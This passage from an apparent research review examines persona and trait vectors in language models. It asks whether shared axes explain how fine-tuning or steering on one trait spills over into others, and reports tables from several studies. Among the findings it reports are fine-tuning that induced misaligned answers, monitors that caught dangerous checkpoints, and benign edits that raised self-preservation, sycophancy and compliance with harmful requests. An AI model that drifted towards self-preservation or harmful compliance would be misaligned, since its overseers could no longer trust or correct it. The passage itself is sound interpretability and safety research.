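| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.6% | 67.2% | 68.1% | 50.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.4% | 90.3% | 66.5% | 36.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 91.9% | 89.0% | 64.0% | 55.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.6% | 98.3% | 78.0% | 77.9% |
| All 48 runs | 78.6% | 56.9% | 54.5% | – |

The first component is larger than chance in every model, but the chance baseline is high. Random drift alone can reach 64% to 78% within a single model, because there are only twelve runs per model, the longest drifts dominate and the traits overlap. A first component of 60% could therefore have arisen by chance. Whitening lowers the pooled figure by 22 points, so a good part of that figure came from the overlap between traits. The whitened figure of 56.9% can't be compared with the 54.5% for random drift, which Nghiem and colleagues calculated without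 whitening. In the full activation space, random drift reached only 13% to 24%, well below the observed 37% to 78%.

These controls show that the runs drifted in similar directions, but not why. Random drifts have no common direction, so a shift that every fine-tuning run produces would exceed the random-drift null just as easily as a change in character would. Whitening would not remove such a shift, and centring might not either, because the runs drifted by very different amounts.

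The mathematics runs suggest that part of the component is a shift common to all directions. In Llama and Gemma, training on mathematics moved the model in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. In Mistral and Qwen, harmless data produced a smaller drift that was less aligned with the component. Hunter and colleagues also found that much of the spillover from fine-tuning does not depend on the targeted trait.

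A matched experiment also suggests that the first component reflects a generic shift. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned the four models on reckless advice about extreme sports, and separately on harmless answers to the same questions. The reckless advice made 7.4% to 26.4% of responses misaligned, and the harmless answers at most 0.46%. Both moved the models along the first component, and in Llama the harmless answers produced 72% as much drift as the reckless ones. Harmless fine-tuning may slightly weaken a model's character, in which case the shift would be both generic and about character. Even then, the component couldn't serve as a measure of badness by itself.

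The other six dimensions carry information that the first component lacks. Two of the Llama runs had nearly the same position on the first component, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. A monitor that used only the distance along the first component missed 18.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, while one that used all seven trait scores missed 1.8%. The first component alone still did better than monitors that used seven random directions, which missed 43.9%, or seven directions for unrelated qualities such as formality and humour, which missed 36.9%.

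### Applying the checks to the character axes

Geng and colleagues give the strongest evidence against a constant shift. They subtracted one pole from its opposite, and the model was playing a character at both, so the effect of role-play itself largely cancels. The average of their 385 vectors is only 6.8% as long as a typical vector. Averaging 385 perpendicular vectors would give 5.1%, so hardly any common shift remains. Subtracting the average lowered the correlation with human ratings only from 0.7647 to 0.7645.

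The first component carries 37% of the variance, even though the average cosine between the trait vectors is 0.003. As *VIAS* warns, an average near zero doesn't rule out shared axes, because the scales have arbitrary orientations and positive and negative overlaps cancel. The vectors also reflect their own traits rather than one effect common to all, since directions for the same trait, extracted with different pairs of characters, had a median similarity of 0.595.

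Lu and colleagues subtracted the mean from their role vectors, so a constant effect of role-play can't explain their first component either. An effect that varies across the vectors might, because their analysis mixed full and partial role-play. Repeating the analysis with only the full role-play vectors would show how much of the component depends on the mixture. The number of components needed to reach 70% of the variance, 4 in Gemma and 19 in Llama, also reveals little about the size of the first one, which could carry as little as 18% in Gemma and 4% in Llama.

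Emotion vectors are a useful comparison because researchers have cleaned them more carefully. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, applied an earlier analysis of Claude to the base version of Gemma 2 27B. Claude wrote 205,200 short stories, each depicting one of 171 emotions. Hollowell averaged Gemma's activations for each emotion, subtracted the mean over all emotions, and removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral dialogues. The first component still carried 26.7% of the variance, close to the roughly 27% found for Claude. It runs from pleasant to unpleasant emotions and has a correlation of 0.72 with human ratings of pleasantness. None of 5,000 random reshufflings of the ratings produced a correlation as strong.

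Usman's first component accounted for 59.5%, but it is much weaker evidence. Two of the seven styles, urgency and seeking approval, had a cosine of 0.957, so they are nearly the same direction counted twice. Some of the agreement Usman reports between the component and a positive–negative axis (a cosine of 0.951) was inevitable, because that axis is the difference between the averages of three negative and two positive styles, which are five of the same seven vectors. The calm baseline also isn't neutral, because in it the model is asked for its most truthful answer.

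The table compares the five studies. Except for Nghiem and colleagues, the random baseline is what independent directions of equal length would give.

| Study | First component | Random baseline | Could a common shift explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | 37% | about 0.5% | No |
| Lu and colleagues (roles) | at least 4% to 18%, depending on the model | about 0.4% | Not a constant one, but perhaps the mix of full and partial role-play |
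| Hollowell | 27% | about 0.8% | Not a constant one |
| Usman | 60% | under 20% | Partly, because of the rescaling |
| Nghiem and colleagues | 79% | up to 55% | Partly, especially in Llama and Gemma |

The results from Geng and colleagues and from Hollowell pass both checks, and those from Lu and colleagues pass with a reservation about partial role-play. The two largest components are the least secure because each comes from only seven directions or seven scores, and with so few, a first component can easily explain a high percentage of the variance.

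Independent random directions are a weak baseline, though, because a model's activations vary far more along some directions than others whatever the text is about. Even meaningless contrasts would therefore overlap to some extent. Hollowell's use of neutral dialogues largely addresses this problem. For traits, researchers could extract a few hundred directions from contrasts with no psychological content, such as two neutral instructions with different wording, and measure how large their first component is.

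Shuffling labels can't distinguish a trait from a generic shift, because it cancels both. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* used shuffling to test single trait directions, randomly swapping the labels of responses that did and did not show the trait before taking the difference. Steering with the resulting vectors did not raise the trait, which shows that the real vectors contain more than noise. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) reports that persona components are largely stable across a model's layers, but a generic shift could be just as stable, so stability can't distinguish the two either.

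### The list decides what there is to find

Even a component that passes every check describes only the traits or roles on the list. A list of only professions would contain little of the contrast between consultants and ghosts, so similarity to the assistant might explain much less of the variance. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) centres its vectors as Lu and colleagues do. But it uses deceptive and honest characters, or sycophantic and non-sycophantic ones, so honesty is one of the main differences a component can capture.

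Hollowell's results show that the choice of emotions can affect the components. The second emotion component had a correlation of 0.67 with human ratings of arousal (how activated or calm an emotion is), but arousal no longer lined up with the second component when Hollowell repeated the analysis using only the 45 emotions that have those ratings. The pleasantness axis appeared with both lists. It also appears in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), where its correlation with human ratings peaked between 0.72 and 0.83 across two models and two sets of stories. But its exact direction depended on which model had written the stories, so the text affects the result as well as the list of emotions.

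Nghiem and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they dropped traits. With only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility, the first component rotated 45 degrees from the original (a cosine of 0.70), but the monitor detected misalignment as well as before. The first component can therefore change a lot while the information needed to predict behaviour stays the same.

*PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026) examined a much larger and more varied list of about 2,000 personas, from paediatricians to literary characters, in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its results suggest that personas differ in more ways than one or two axes can describe. The paper compared the variation among neighbouring personas with the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which describes the eigenvalues that pure noise would produce, and found between 15 and 23 dimensions with more variation than noise would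 produce. A constant shift can't inflate this count, because it cancels when one persona is subtracted from another. One axis could still dominate across the whole set, since the test covers only differences between similar personas. But those differences matter most to a developer who wants to adjust a trait slightly, and a broad axis may describe them poorly.

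## Whether shared axes predict which traits move

A component can be large and really concern character, yet be useless for predicting spillover. Hunter and colleagues measured spillover among 24 traits and compared several ways of predicting it on the same data.

### Measuring spillover among 24 traits

The traits range from agreeableness and cooperation to narcissism and spitefulness, and include some specific to AI, such as claiming to be sentient. Hunter and colleagues raised each trait in up to four ways: instructing the model to show it in a system prompt, putting eight example answers in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 such answers, and using reinforcement learning to reward high scores on the trait. They used the chat model Qwen3.5-9B, its base version, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, a much larger chat model.

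A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100. The researchers converted each score $s$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$ with $q = (s+0.5)/101$, then averaged the results over at least 100 test questions per trait and divided by the standard deviation. The conversion stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 90 to 99 counts more than five times as much as a rise from 50 to 59. This keeps changes visible in traits where the model already scores near 0 or 100.

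Overlap between tests could produce spillover by itself. If a question about narcissism also elicits spiteful answers, the two scores will tend to move together. The researchers therefore scored every reference answer on all the other traits, and rewrote or replaced any question whose high and low answers differed on more than one of those traits.

In the median run, untargeted traits moved 27% as far as the target. The ratio stayed between 20% and 31% across methods and models, and edits that moved their target further also moved other traits further. The researchers excluded 24 of the 240 attempts to raise a trait because they failed. These included every attempt to fine-tune the two chat models to be more agreeable or to care more about the user, perhaps because both models already scored highly on those traits. The results therefore don't cover fine-tuning that makes a chat model warmer,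 which Ibrahim and colleagues measured.

### Which forecasts work

The table shows how well each forecast matched the measured spillover from fine-tuning, across all pairs of traits and all three models. The figures are rank correlations, which compare only the order of the effects.

| Forecast of how fine-tuning for trait A shifts trait B | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning in the other two models | 0.71 |
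| The average shift in B when fine-tuning for other traits (drift) | 0.58 |
| A system prompt for A in the same model | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for A in the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in humans | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |
| The effect of B on A (symmetry) | 0.18 |

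The agreement between models shows that spillover is not random. But all three models learned from the same answers, so the agreement could come from those answers as easily as from shared axes. System prompts are more informative because they involve no training, and their effects still predicted those of fine-tuning fairly well. However, the model that wrote the training answers had probably followed the same prompts.

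The forecast from human psychology is in effect a shared-axis forecast. Claude gave each trait a position on six factors drawn from personality research, such as neuroticism and conscientiousness, and predicted spillover mainly from the cosine between two traits' positions. The predictions had a correlation of 0.32 with the measured spillover overall, and 0.41 for the pairs most strongly related in humans. Both are well below the 0.58 from drift, which ignores trait A. A forecast based on axes measured in the model might do better, since these axes came from studies of people and Claude chose the positions by judgement.

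Claude also made forecasts under other assumptions, including that traits are directions in activation space and that spillover follows their alignment. The correlation was between 0.21 and 0.35 under every assumption. Claude could read only the definitions and test questions, not the models' activations, so these forecasts test its guesses about the geometry. None of the forecasts in the table uses measured directions.

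### Drift that does not depend on the trait

Drift can be mistaken for the effect of a particular edit. On average, fine-tuning runs made Qwen3.5-9B more likely to claim sentience (by 0.72 standard deviations), more willing to comply with harmful requests (by 0.56) and less caring towards the user (by 0.99).

Much of the apparent link between cooperation and bad traits is probably drift. Averaged over the three models, training for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and lowered care for the user by 0.52. But Qwen drifted in both directions whichever trait it was trained for, and its average loss of care was larger than the loss Hunter and colleagues report for cooperation.

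As a control, the researchers trained three copies of each model on similar datasets that targeted no particular trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, this shifted traits about half as much as typical spillover. For example, care for the user fell by 0.34 and claims of sentience rose by 0.15. Across traits and models, these shifts correlated with drift at 0.46. Fine-tuning of any kind therefore causes some drift, but training towards a specific trait seems to add more.

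Qwen3.5-9B mostly drifted towards its own base version. Across the 24 traits, its drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base and chat models, and at 0.72 after adjusting for a general pull towards the middle of the scale. The natural explanation is that almost any fine-tuning partly undoes the training that produced the assistant.

This fits the idea that edits move a model away from its assistant character, but a shared axis predicts a different pattern. Edits to traits on opposite sides of the axis should move the model in opposite directions along it, whereas drift is the part of the movement that stays the same whichever trait one edits. Nobody has measured how much of this drift lies along the Assistant Axis.

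Imitation may also contribute to drift. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained copies of a small Llama model on ordinary answers written by three other models. The copies' traits shifted towards those of the model that wrote the answers. The match was close for Qwen3-8B (a correlation of 0.90) and fairly close for GPT-4.1 mini (0.71), but no better than chance for Nemotron (0.38). Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the training answers in the main experiment, so some of the drift there may be movement towards Claude's traits.

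### Why the effects differ in the two directions

If cosines alone determined spillover, raising A would shift B by the same amount as raising B shifts A. The last row of the table tests this. The correlation is 0.18, so the effect in one direction poorly predicts the effect in the other. The test excludes near-zero mirrored effects on traits already close to an end of the scale, where a shift might not have had room to show.

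Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. Training for spitefulness raised power-seeking by 0.43, while training for power-seeking raised spitefulness by 0.12.

Unequal sensitivity could explain such differences in size. If almost any edit moves narcissism easily and honesty hardly at all, editing honesty will shift narcissism much more than editing narcissism shifts honesty, even though the cosine is the same. Ong and colleagues found strong evidence of unequal sensitivity in steering. The behaviour they measured explained 34% to 49% of the variance in the size of side effects, depending on the model, while the behaviour they steered explained 5% to 15%. Ranking behaviours by their average response to other edits identified the largest side effects better than the researchers' own forecasting method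 did.

Unlike sensitivity, drift can reverse the sign of an effect. Suppose A and B overlap enough that training for either one raises the other by 0.2, but fine-tuning of any kind also lowers B by 0.5 and raises A by 0.3. Overall, training for A then lowers B by 0.3, and training for B raises A by 0.5.

A rough calculation suggests that drift isn't the whole explanation either. With a correlation of 0.58, drift accounts for about a third of the variance in spillover (0.58² ≈ 0.34). Pairs of models agree at about 0.69, so roughly that share of the variance is reproducible. Subtracting drift's share leaves 0.69 − 0.34 = 0.35 for effects that depend on the edited trait. If those effects were symmetric, the correlation between the two directions should be at least 0.35, about twice what Hunter and colleagues found. The estimate treats rank correlations as ordinary ones and ignores differences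 in edit strength, but the gap is large.

Reinforcement learning gave much more symmetric results, with a correlation of 0.56, possibly because the model learns from its own answers and so doesn't pick up another writer's habits. Cosines may therefore predict spillover better for reinforcement learning than for fine-tuning on examples, though nobody has tested this.

Steering involves no training, so the drift from fine-tuning can't explain why Ong and colleagues found pairs with opposite signs. Noise can't explain many of them either. When the researchers randomly split the test prompts in half, 95% to 100% of these pairs showed both signs in both halves.

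*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) gives an approximation that allows opposite signs. For a small edit, the change in a feature is roughly the steering strength times the inner product of the steering direction and the feature's sensitivity direction. The sensitivity direction is the one along which the feature's activation rises fastest. If the same holds for traits, the direction that raises B most may not be the vector researchers use to steer B.

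Each trait then needs two numbers per shared axis. One is $m$, how far editing the trait moves the model along the axis, and the other is $s$, how strongly the trait responds to movement along it. For a single axis,

$$S(A \to B) \approx m_A\, s_B$$

As an invented example, suppose the axis runs from brief to elaborate answers, and longer answers score higher on both thoroughness ($s = 0.4$) and disclosing uncertainty ($s = 0.6$). Steering towards thoroughness makes answers longer ($m = 0.5$), but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes them shorter ($m = -0.3$). Steering towards thoroughness therefore raises disclosure by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, while steering towards disclosure lowers thoroughness by 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. One shared axis can thus produce effects with opposite signs, so asymmetry rules out forecasts that use only cosines between steering vectors, but it doesn't rule out shared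 axes in general.

### Three groups of traits that move together

Hunter and colleagues also looked for axes in the behaviour itself, using factor analysis, which searches for a few hidden factors that could explain why scores rise and fall together. They treated each edited copy of a model as one person taking a personality test. Each model had 73 to 89 copies, and the analysis used the 19 traits closest to human personality. Before running it, they subtracted the average shift for each editing method, which removes most of the drift.

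Three factors accounted for about half of the variance:

- Narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking, power-seeking and sycophancy rise together.
- Agreeableness and care for the user rise together, while punitiveness and spitefulness fall.
- Honesty and humility rise with cooperation and rule-based ethics.

The factors were nearly the same in all three models. The cosine between one model's factor loadings and the average of the other two was at least 0.92. With shuffled data, the cosine exceeded 0.58 only 5% of the time.

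These results partly support the view that the main axes separate good traits from bad, because most people would call one end of each factor better than the other. But the factors are separate, so an edit can make a model less caring without making it less honest. The analysis can't show whether one axis dominates, because the researchers rotated the factors so that each trait would load mainly on one, which spreads the variance across them. The number of factors is also uncertain. The fine-tuning runs alone support only one or two, probably because each model had only 14 to 18 runs.

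The factors also fail to predict one of the most important changes, the rise in self-preservation. Benign edits raised this trait more often than any other worrying trait, especially when the edit trained the model to claim sentience. Yet its strongest loading on any factor was only −0.07, so a forecast based on these three axes would predict almost no change in it. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model is right about the general direction of these changes but incomplete, partly because the editing method affects the spillover.

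### The same traits in the model's activations

The researchers looked for matching axes inside a model, but they used an earlier model and an earlier set of traits, so the results don't apply directly to the three factors above. They fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each for a different trait, and measured how far the average activation at layer 31 moved on 50 neutral prompts.

All 276 cosines between these shifts were positive, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84. The fine-tuned models all shared one drift axis, which accounted for about 52% of the length of each shift. This axis alone therefore adds about 0.27 (0.52²) to the cosine between any two shifts.

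After the researchers removed the drift axis, traits that their earlier factor analysis had placed at opposite ends, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, were no more opposed than random pairs. Of the six behavioural factors in that analysis, only empathy appeared in the activations more clearly than expected by chance.

This counts against the idea that fine-tuning moves a model back and forth along a few axes of character, but it is weaker evidence about trait directions in general. The model was answering neutral prompts, where a trait such as resource acquisition may have little chance to show. A shift from fine-tuning also contains everything the model learned from the examples, whereas contrasting two poles, as Geng and colleagues did, cancels much of what the poles share. Hahm and colleagues created couplings between invented characters' behaviours, which show another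 way traits can move together without clear opposites in the activations.

### Cosines and the side effects of steering

Steering allows a more direct test, because the researcher chooses the direction of the edit. In *PERSONA*, adding the nervous vector to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at a strength of 2 raised nervousness from 13.0 to 96.8 out of 100. Carelessness rose only from 2.8 to 18.2, even though the vectors for the two traits have a cosine of 0.60.

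Adding the careless vector at a strength of 1 raised the model's carelessness score by 81 points, from 2.8 to 83.8. If the two vectors have similar lengths, adding the nervous vector at a strength of 2 moves the model 2 × 0.60 = 1.2 units along the careless direction, compared with 1 unit for the careless vector. Yet the nervous vector raised carelessness by only 15.4 points. Either the rest of the nervous vector counteracts this movement, or the part it shares with the careless vector isn't what makes the model careless.

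The same experiments suggest that side effects can be predictable even when cosines don't predict their size. Adding the inventive vector raised carelessness by 0.7 points, and adding the nervous vector raised it by 7.7. If these effects add, using both vectors should give 2.8 + 0.7 + 7.7 = 11.2, and *PERSONA* reports exactly that score. This is a single combination at moderate strength, so it doesn't show that side effects always add up.

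Similar vectors can also have opposite effects on a third behaviour. Harmful prompts succeeded 25.3% of the time on the unsteered model, 29.1% with the careless vector and 21.1% with the nervous one. These changes are small, but one would expect them to go in the same direction if the overlap between the vectors determined their effects.

Ong and colleagues ran a much larger test. They fitted a regression of measured side effects on the cosines between steering vectors, holding out one behaviour at a time and predicting its effects from the rest. They then repeated the test with the steering unchanged, but removed the largest component the vectors share before computing the cosines, so that the predictions used only the remaining overlap.

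They also tried whitening the vectors, which here means scaling down the directions in which the model's activations vary most on ordinary text. The table shows the share of variance in side effects that each forecast explained.

| Model | Cosine | Cosine, shared component removed | Whitened cosine | Whitened cosine, shared component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 6% | 6% | 21% | under 1% |
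| Gemma 3 12B | 1% | 23% | 23% | 3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19% | 3% | 16–17% | 3% |

After whitening, nearly all the predictive power comes from one shared component in all three models. This is some of the best evidence that a shared axis predicts spillover and that the residual overlap between two traits adds little. But the forecasts explain less than a quarter of the variance at best, so most of the variation in spillover depends on something else.

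The unwhitened results for Gemma 3 12B seem to show the opposite, since removing the shared component raised the figure from 1% to 23%. The model's largest component may be a generic one that adds to many cosines without affecting behaviour, which would hide the useful part until the generic component is removed. Whichever explanation is right, researchers can't assume that the largest shared component predicts side effects.

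The most direct test of the shared-axis account would be to regress measured spillover on traits' projections onto the top few components, but no study appears to have done this. Ong and colleagues come closest, but they compare overall cosines with and without a single component. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses the geometry of sparse-autoencoder features to predict how easily they can be steered, and leaves the side effects of steering to future work.

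Cosines do better at predicting the sign of an effect. For the tenth of effects they predicted to be largest, cosines gave the right sign 66% to 75% of the time. The researchers' own method uses separate directions for steering and detecting a behaviour, and estimates how the edit changes in later layers. Its signs were right 68% to 78% of the time, which is not clearly better. It ranked all the side effects of a new edit more accurately, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.39 compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosines. The consistency of repeated measurements would allow correlations of 0.83 to 0.91, so both methods miss much of what is predictable.

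### One dominant pattern of side effects

A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in Ong and colleagues' table of side effects. It ranges from showing more initiative, giving more examples and explaining step by step to writing short, punchy answers. This doesn't match either assistant-likeness or good versus bad. The more an edit changed the length of the answers, the more strongly it tended to contribute to the pattern, with a correlation of 0.93 to 0.94.

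The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted the scores for answer length, so it probably doesn't just reflect a judge's preference for longer answers. It was much weaker without steering, where the largest pattern in the same 67 scores explained only about 10% of the variance. The list of behaviours includes many coding, tutoring and writing skills but few moral traits, so a list closer to Geng and colleagues' might have produced a different main pattern.

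Even this large pattern leaves many individual side effects unexplained. Between 43% and 50% of the significant side effects came mostly from something else, and at least 80% kept their sign after the researchers removed the pattern. In the two Gemma models, safety behaviours were among those that fit the pattern least. It explained 41% to 43% of the effects on four core safety behaviours, compared with about 70% of the effects in general. A developer who relied on the main axis in these models would therefore get some of the least accurate forecasts for safety behaviours, where mistakes could matter most.

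### Twenty values arranged in a circle

Research on human values can be used to predict which traits will shift together, without measuring the model. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged values in a circle, with compatible values such as achievement and power close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering a model towards one value affects the others in the order the circle predicts.

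They used 20 values spaced 18 degrees apart, and took the expected similarity of two values to be the cosine of the angle between them. This is equivalent to assuming two shared axes and no residual part. If value A is at angle $\theta_A$, its projections on the two axes are $\cos\theta_A$ and $\sin\theta_A$, and the sum of products for two values is

$$\cos\theta_A\cos\theta_B + \sin\theta_A\sin\theta_B = \cos(\theta_A - \theta_B)$$

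The researchers tested seven steering methods on base versions of Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Four derive a vector from the activations of contrasting answers, as most studies of traits do. The other three optimise the vector directly until the model prefers the wanted answer. The cosine similarities between contrast vectors matched the circle moderately well, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.51, but those between optimised vectors did not match it significantly.

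They then steered towards each value and measured how often the model chose the answer that expressed each of the other 19, giving 380 effects per method. They subtracted two averages from each effect, one for the steered value and one for the measured value. The remaining differences can't come from some edits being stronger overall or some values being easier to shift, so this is a better control than a plain comparison of cosines.

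With contrast vectors, steering towards a value tended to help its neighbours more than values further round the circle. The correlation between closeness and average effect ranged from 0.33 to 0.83 in Qwen and from 0.43 to 0.99 in Llama. With optimised vectors, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 in Qwen and was negative in Llama. There are only ten distances on the circle, so a correlation below about 0.65 could easily be due to chance. However, the difference between the two kinds of vector appeared in both models.

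In Qwen, some optimised vectors changed their target value about as much as the contrast vectors did, but their effects on other values did not follow the circle. This is good evidence that geometry affects spillover. But a correlation over averages is weak evidence about individual pairs. Each value seems to have had only about 20 test questions, so one answer could change a score by 5 percentage points.

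Geometry also predicted whether a method's side effects followed the circle only slightly better than steering strength did. Across the 14 combinations of method and model, Abootorabi and colleagues' main measure of orderly spillover had a correlation of 0.84 with the geometric match to the circle and 0.78 with steering strength, measured as the size of the effect on the target value. With only 14 cases, this difference is very weak evidence that geometry is the better predictor.

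Some of the circular order may come from the examples, because real arguments often express several values and neighbouring values are likely to share arguments. When the researchers favoured examples labelled with a single value, the match between the standard contrast vectors and the circle fell from 0.46 to 0.32 in Qwen and from 0.50 to 0.43 in Llama. They did not repeat the steering test on those examples.

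The result may also be weaker in the models people use. In the chat version of Qwen3.5-9B, the same vectors matched the circle at 0.24, about half the figure for the base model. The researchers did not test how steering one value affects the others in the chat version.

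## Whether removing the shared component stops the spillover

An axis can predict spillover without causing it. A more direct test is to remove the axis from an edit and check whether the other traits still change. Most experiments so far have removed more than one axis, and their results conflict.

### Three ways to remove an overlap

The simplest method subtracts from a trait direction its projection onto one axis, which leaves any other overlap between traits in place. A second method makes a set of directions perpendicular to one another. Gram–Schmidt keeps the first direction and removes from each later one its overlap with those before it, so the result depends on the order. Symmetric orthogonalisation adjusts all the directions at once, changing them as little as possible.

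A third method keeps the original directions and changes how much of each goes into the edit. Adding $\alpha_k$ times each direction $d_k$ gives a total push of $\sum_k G_{jk}\alpha_k$ along direction $d_j$, where $G$ is the Gram matrix of these directions. To get a chosen set of pushes $w$, a developer sets $\alpha = G^{-1}w$.

Suppose traits A and B have a cosine of 0.7, and the developer wants a push of 1 along A and none along B:

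$$\alpha_A + 0.7\,\alpha_B = 1, \qquad 0.7\,\alpha_A + \alpha_B = 0$$

The second equation gives $\alpha_B = -0.7\,\alpha_A$, so the first gives $\alpha_A = 1/0.51 = 1.96$ and $\alpha_B = -1.37$. The edit therefore adds almost twice the usual amount of A and subtracts a large amount of B. Its squared length is $\alpha^\top G\,\alpha = 1.96$, so the steering vector is 1.4 times as long as A alone. If the cosine were 0.95, it would be 3.2 times as long, and long steering vectors are more likely to damage the text.

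The table applies the methods to this pair, with every edit scaled to give the same push along A.

| Method | Push along A | Push along B | Length of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Symmetric orthogonalisation | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.08 |
| Inverse Gram matrix | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.40 |
| Removing the pair's common axis | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.58 |

Symmetric orthogonalisation makes the two new directions perpendicular to each other, but the new direction for A still overlaps with the original direction for B, so the method removes less than half of the geometric spillover here. The last row is an extreme case because the axis comes from only these two traits. Removing that axis leaves only the difference between the two traits, so raising A lowers B by the same amount. An axis derived from many other traits would usually have a milder effect.

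### Four values in answers about climate change

Pan and colleagues tested the inverse Gram matrix on four values: factual accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to future generations. They extracted a direction for each value by comparing a model's activations under a persona that emphasises it with those under a neutral prompt. In Llama 3.2 3B, the cosines between the directions ranged from 0.54 to 0.87. One shared component accounted for 70.8% of their variance according to the paper's text, or 76.7% according to its eigenvalue table.

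All four directions contribute about equally to this component, which Pan and colleagues interpret as a general tendency to "be opinionated". It is probably a generic component that comes from comparing instructed responses with neutral ones, so the experiment tests removing such a component better than it tests removing an axis of character.

They steered towards one value at a time on 200 questions about climate change. A judge model, DeepSeek-Chat, compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and chose which emphasised each value more. It judged every pair three times with the order randomised, and the majority decided, with a tie counting as half a win. A win rate of 50% means steering made no difference. Spillover is the average win rate on the three untargeted values, and the net effect is the target's win rate minus the spillover.

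The table gives results for the same kind of direction in three models. The published percentages are rounded, so subtracting them gives slightly different values for some net effects.

| Model | Correction | Target | Spillover | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Inverse Gram | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 50.2% | 48.9% | 1.2% |
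| Llama 3.1 8B | Inverse Gram | 52.9% | 48.9% | 4.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 59.6% | 57.1% | 2.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Inverse Gram | 65.0% | 57.8% | 7.2% |

In the smallest model, the correction more than doubled the net effect, and the difference is statistically significant. When GPT-4o judged 50 of the questions, its scores gave almost the same net effect for corrected steering. The correction also changed individual answers. When a user asked how to get a landlord to install better insulation, uncorrected steering towards accuracy produced an argument about cost savings, while corrected steering produced advice to inspect the attic and walls, take photographs and measure the insulation.

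However, the main result is not quite a reduction in unwanted change. Uncorrected steering hardly affected the other values on average, with a spillover of 49.4%. The correction lowered them, bringing spillover to 42.9%, although the geometry implies that it should not push them at all. This is useful for making one value stand out, but less so for keeping the others as they were. Increases and decreases in different values may also have cancelled out in the uncorrected average.

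In the other two models, spillover did not fall, and all of the improvement came from a stronger effect on the target. Qwen is more informative because its uncorrected spillover was clearly above 50%, so there was spillover to remove.

Results from the smallest model are also evidence against overlap as the main cause of the spillover. Directions taken from classifiers overlapped little, with cosines of at most 0.21 with one another. Steering with them without any correction gave a target effect of 55.5% and a spillover of 49.7%, almost the same as steering with the heavily overlapping directions. If overlap caused most of the spillover, the two sets should have differed much more.

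The correction did help when Pan and colleagues increased the number of values to eight. Uncorrected steering towards accuracy emphasised the other values more than accuracy, for a net effect of −33.4%, and the correction brought this to −3.7%. But in a separate test on medical ethics, where the directions overlapped less than in the climate test, the average gain was larger (11.7 points, against 8.1). This difference is uncertain because the medical test used only 50 questions, compared with 200 in the main climate test.

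The correction may also have helped by making the steering vector longer. It lengthens a vector by a factor of about 1.9 on average with the smallest model's eigenvalues, unless the result is rescaled. Pan and colleagues aimed for a vector about 15% as long as the model's activations, and the comparison is fair only if both versions met that target. In a smaller sweep over steering strengths, uncorrected steering at a strength of 45 had a net effect of 11.7%, similar to the 10.4% for corrected steering at 26. The sweep used 20 questions per setting, so this similarity is only a reason to check whether vector length contributed.

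Even a fair comparison would not isolate the effect of the first component, because the inverse Gram matrix removes all the overlaps at once. In the smallest model, it reduces the first component's average share of the edit's squared length from about 77% to 2% and raises the weakest component's share from 3% to 57%. Either change could explain the improvement. Pan and colleagues did not test removing the first component alone, which would have separated the effects of the two changes.

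### Lowering sycophancy without losing warmth

Ibrahim and colleagues found that training for warmth also raised sycophancy, so the two traits are a natural pair to test. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama 2 7B Chat less sycophantic while keeping it warm.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
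| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, ordinary method | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, corrected for overlap | 51.5 | 42.0 |

The correction computes an activation's coordinates along the two trait vectors, changes them, and converts the result back into an activation. This adds a combination of the original vectors to the activation, so this method also works by changing how much of each vector is added.

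Sycophancy is the same in the last two rows, so the correction increased warmth without increasing sycophancy. It recovered 12 of the 31.5 points of warmth that the ordinary method lost. Ogasawara and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining loss is inherent in the relationship between the two traits. For instance, an answer that stops agreeing with the user may read as less warm.

Lowering sycophancy reduced warmth by 35 points, whereas raising warmth left sycophancy almost unchanged. The second result doesn't contradict Ibrahim and colleagues, because the warmth vector raised warmth by only 4.5 points and the model was already highly sycophantic.

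### Making the Big Five directions perpendicular

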